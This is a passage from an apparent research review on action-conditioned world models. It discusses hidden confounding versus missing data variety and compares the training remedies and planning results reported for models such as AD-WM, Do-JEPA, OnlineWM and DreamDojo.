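| Recordings of people with other goals | Help | Do not help if these people react to the same hidden cause |
| Actions chosen at random | Supply the missing cases | Cut the link with the hidden cause |

Several recent papers use causal language without separating hidden confounding from missing variety in the data. In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call background scenery a "confounder" when it leaks into a model's representation of an action. The scenery is not a hidden confounder, because it is visible in the video and need not have influenced what the person did. In *OnlineWM*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that fails to look up while walking because people rarely do both at once. They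 present their remedy as a way to learn causes instead of "spurious correlations", but the problem they describe is missing variety.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) comes closer to real confounding. It starts from the case where a hidden cause influences both the behaviour policy and the scene. In its synthetic test, a hidden context links the action to three irrelevant variables and so confounds the action's apparent effect on them. But the context does not affect the objects the action is meant to move, so this test also omits the harder case, in which a hidden cause changes the outcome that matters for planning.

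### Changing only the action

The most direct test of a world model is to hold the starting state fixed, change the action and see how the prediction changes. Nam and colleagues calculate how far the predicted latent state moves, on average, when they replace the recorded action with others. The models responded less where the demonstrators' behaviour was most uniform, such as near the narrow gap between two rooms. This fits the proof, but a weak response is not always a mistake, because pushing harder changes nothing if a robot is already against a wall.

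Wei and colleagues use two tests of this kind on DreamDojo, a large robot world model that generates video. In the first, they give it an action of zero. The robot should stay still, but in DreamDojo's videos it keeps moving. In the second, they take a sequence of actions from one video and apply it to the opening frame of another. The robot should make the same movements as in the source video, but it does not.

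A simulator allows a stricter test because it can return to the same state and carry out each action. *AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting points in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. It compared five kinds of model, each trained three times. How well a model ranked all 300 sequences did not predict its success at planning (the rank correlation was −0.40). A better predictor was whether the 30 sequences it rated highest included one that was nearly the best (0.86). The planner builds its next round of guesses from those 30, so mistakes about the rest do little harm.

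Ordinary prediction error was misleading in the same experiment. The LeWM baseline had the lowest error on recorded transitions but the worst planning results, although each model measures error in its own latent space, so the errors are not strictly comparable. Image accuracy can mislead too. Across Wei and colleagues' generated videos, a standard measure of it explained only 14% of the variation in how well the robot followed its actions. A robot arm fills a small part of the picture, so a video can get almost every pixel right while the arm moves the wrong way.

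### Training models to tell actions apart

Most of the proposed remedies change the training objective and leave the planner alone. Qiu and colleagues make two changes to LeWM, neither of which uses a causal graph. Their model, AD-WM, predicts the change from the current latent state instead of predicting the next state from scratch:

ẑ′ = z + f(z, a)

Additional networks then infer the action from z and the predicted ẑ′. If the prediction doesn't depend on the action, they can infer the action only from z, so training pushes the predictor to include the action's effect. The researchers discard these networks before planning.

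On the cube task, with the gripper starting away from the cube, success rose from 3.7% to 52.0%. Predicting changes alone raised it to 34.7%, while the action-recovery networks without it reached 14.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting changes, which does not explicitly require the model to use the action. With the usual starting positions, AD-WM beat LeWM on the cube (90.7% versus 73.3%) but did slightly worse on Push-T (92% versus 94%).

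Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, using V-JEPA 2's encoder. AD-WM picked up and placed an object in 32 of 45 attempts, compared with 19 of 45 for V-JEPA 2's own type of predictor, trained on the same data. Neither model's training data included the laboratory used for the test. People supplied goal images for the grasping, moving and placing stages, so the models only had to plan short movements. The researchers ran each model's trials in a separate block instead of mixing them at random, so other differences between the blocks could have affected the comparison.

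Lee and colleagues identify a weakness in methods that recover the action by minimising squared error. Suppose a control can be set to −2, −1, 1 or 2, and its sign does not affect how far the robot moves. If the robot has moved two metres, the setting was either −2 or 2. The best guess under squared error is their average, 0, which is also the best guess if the distance is unknown. The average squared error is 2.5 either way, so representing distance does not reduce the model's training error.

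In their alternative, contrastive identification of actions, a separate network learns how the demonstrators usually behave and suggests 32 other actions that they might have taken in the same situation. The model must use the next latent state to distinguish the real action from these 32. With this method, knowing that the robot moved two metres helps, because it rules out the actions −1 and 1.

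Over five simulated tasks and two planners, this method raised average planning success from 51.5% for LeWM to 60.8%, compared with 53.9% for squared-error recovery. When the 32 alternatives came from anywhere in the range of possible actions, the network identified the right action most often, but planning success fell below LeWM's on two of the three tasks tested. The network could then reject implausible actions from the situation alone, without using the result. This method also uses no causal graph.

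None of these objectives can supply information about actions that nobody took. Lee and colleagues prove that the next state can reduce the squared error only by as much as the situation leaves unexplained. If the demonstrators always do the same thing in the same situation, the situation already reveals the action, so the next state cannot reduce the error. Picking the real action out from plausible alternatives also fails, because the alternatives are all the same as the real action. These methods therefore make better use of the variety in the recordings, but they do not replace it.

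A world model can respond to an action without responding correctly. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained some networks to recover actions from real transitions and others to recover them from a model's predicted transitions, then tested each network on the kind it had not been trained on. For some models, the network trained on predictions recovered actions from them very easily but failed on real transitions. These models' predictions encoded the action in a way that did not match its real effects.

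In the cube task, Chen and colleagues raised planning success from 74% to 84% by training a model so that actions were recoverable from real transitions. Training for recoverability from predicted transitions raised it only to 78%, although the error in recovering actions from predictions fell by more than two-thirds. Across many versions of the models, recoverability from real transitions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for low prediction error.

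### Seeking out failed predictions

If the recordings lack certain actions, another remedy is to collect examples of them. OnlineWM does this for an eight-billion-parameter video model by running 32 copies of Minecraft during training. In each copy, it tries eight random actions from the same moment and measures the model's error in predicting each result.

Miao and colleagues found that always training on the worst prediction made learning unstable. Their method, which uses no causal graph, therefore separates the difficulty of the scene (the average error over the eight actions) from the extra difficulty of each action. It trains on one of the easier actions in visually difficult scenes and one of the harder actions in simple scenes. A further objective trains the model to predict the real result of an action and avoid the most similar-looking result of another action from the same moment.

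| Training | Action accuracy | Visual quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.240 | 0.820 |
| Random actions in the game | 0.356 | 0.800 |
| Selected actions | 0.393 | 0.805 |
| Selected actions and comparison of results | 0.425 | 0.812 |
| Real game video | – | 0.815 |

Action accuracy measures how often the camera movement in the generated video matches the command. The original model had the lowest action accuracy but the highest visual score, higher than the real game's. Miao and colleagues caution that this score is not directly comparable because the original model does not produce videos in Minecraft's style. Still, a model can get a high visual score without following commands.

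The improvement over random actions came from choosing more useful examples and comparing their results. Hidden confounding cannot explain it, because a program chose the actions at random in both data sets. Miao and colleagues did not test whether this approach also improves planning.

### Running the same moment twice

Do-JEPA trains a model on interventions. A simulator saves its complete state, including its random numbers, and runs forward twice, once with an action a and once with a reference action such as doing nothing. Any difference between the two results is the effect of the action. The model makes a prediction for each run, and training penalises the squared error in the predicted difference:

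‖(ẑ_a − ẑ_ref) − (z_a − z_ref)‖²

Because the two runs share the same chance events, the comparison answers a counterfactual question.

Resani and Shi compare this with a control model that learns from both runs but treats them as separate examples. On Push-T, the new objective reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% in latent space, but improvements in the block's predicted movement were smaller. When the training and test actions came from natural demonstrations, the error in the predicted effect on the block fell by 13.5%. In another test, with pairs unlike most of those in training, this error rose by 3% in the cases where the block moved.

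In a second simulator, a robot finger pushes a block. When the researchers changed the block's mass and friction, the model trained with the new objective had about 20% less error in predicted effects than the control, but its ordinary predictions were about 50% worse. Adding the objective to an already trained model avoided this decline, but it also made the improvement in predicted effects smaller.

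Better effect predictions did not improve planning. When Resani and Shi added their method to an existing LeWM planner, the planner's success rate changed by at most three percentage points over 600 attempts.

Do-JEPA is the only one of these remedies that learns a causal graph, and it does so only when the state is already divided into objects. In a synthetic system, an action affects one of four objects and the effect then passes around a ring. The order in which the objects respond reveals the graph's arrows, and the model recovered all four. However, a mask that was only encouraged to be sparse assigned the action to an irrelevant variable in every test case, which suggests that sparsity alone may not find the right graph.

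The frame rate also limits what the model can learn. If two steps of a chain A → B → C happen between frames, B and C appear to change together, as they would if A affected each directly. In a larger ring of variables, raising the number of steps between frames from one to four lowered a score for recovering the direct arrows from 0.999 to 0.337 but barely changed the model's ordinary prediction error.

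### Actions inferred from video

Most video does not include a record of actions. A film of someone cooking shows the hands moving but contains no motor commands. Latent action models are designed to fill this gap. An encoder compares two successive frames and produces a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. A world model can then learn from millions of videos with the codes in place of actions. Later, it learns how real commands correspond to codes from a smaller set of robot recordings.

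The code may include anything that helps to reconstruct the second frame, such as camera movement, background changes and chance events. If a cup slips from someone's hand, the code may represent the slip as part of the action. A planner could then "choose" the slip, even though no robot can bring it about at will.

Wei and colleagues found clear signs of leakage in DreamDojo. When they gave the encoder two identical frames, the code should have been close to zero, but it was about half the size of a normal code. They retrained the encoder with three changes:

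- Errors in the hands, robot and handled objects count for more than errors in the background.
- Codes for the same kind of action, such as pouring or opening, should be similar even in different scenes.
- Two identical frames should produce a code close to zero.

The paper describes the method as causal, but the method uses no causal graph. The response to identical frames fell from 0.527 to 0.043. With real robot commands, the smaller version of the world model then followed the intended motion with an average error of 8.24 pixels, down from 12.63. When the command was zero, unwanted movement fell from 10.71 to 5.03 pixels in the smaller version and from 9.36 to 2.18 in the larger one. The improvement was much smaller when the commands came from another video (24.36 to 22.55 pixels in the smaller version).

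Increasing DreamDojo from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters raised its error from 34.00 to 40.29 pixels when it received codes from video. Making the code less sensitive to camera shifts did not always help either. In a separate comparison, removing the objective that keeps the code near zero for identical frames made the encoder respond more to camera shifts, but the model followed robot commands slightly better.

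### What the tests can show about planning

These experiments show that a world model without a causal graph can respond to actions well enough for planning, and that changes to its data and training objective can make its responses much better. The evidence for better planning is weaker than the prediction results might suggest. Qiu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues measured planning success and found improvements, but Resani and Shi found none, and Miao and colleagues did not test it. Wei and colleagues found useful gains of 0.6 to 5 percentage points when they trained robot policies with their action codes, but they did not test planning with the world model in that experiment.

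Most of the tests also use simulators where nothing hidden influences both the action and its result, so they can show that a method handles uniform demonstrations or poor image representations, but not that it handles confounding.

The real-world results are harder to interpret. The people who controlled the robot arms in V-JEPA 2's training data saw the scene directly, so they may have reacted to things the model could not see through its camera. Minecraft players remember places no longer on the screen, and a player who digs towards a remembered cave could make digging look more rewarding than it is. Any resulting bias did not prevent Dreamer 4 or V-JEPA 2 from succeeding at their tasks, but the size of the bias is unknown because nobody compared their predictions with the results of randomly chosen actions in the same situations.

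Training a model to be more sensitive to actions could reinforce the effects of confounding. In the log of the shop whose manager recognises unusual days, a day with full stock is followed by another 90% of the time after an order and 10% of the time without one, although ordering makes no difference on such days. A model trained on this log would respond strongly to an action that has no effect, and it would still do well on a test of sensitivity. An objective that rewards recovering the action from the outcome would encourage the mistake, because the next day's stock helps predict whether the manager placed an order.

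Running each day twice, once with an order and once without, would correct the error if the hidden variables were the same in both runs. A shop with full stock would then have the same stock the next day either way, and Do-JEPA's objective would train the model to predict no difference. This requires a simulator that can restore the hidden variables. In a real shop they cannot be restored, so the learner would have to place some orders at random and compare the averages with and without an order.
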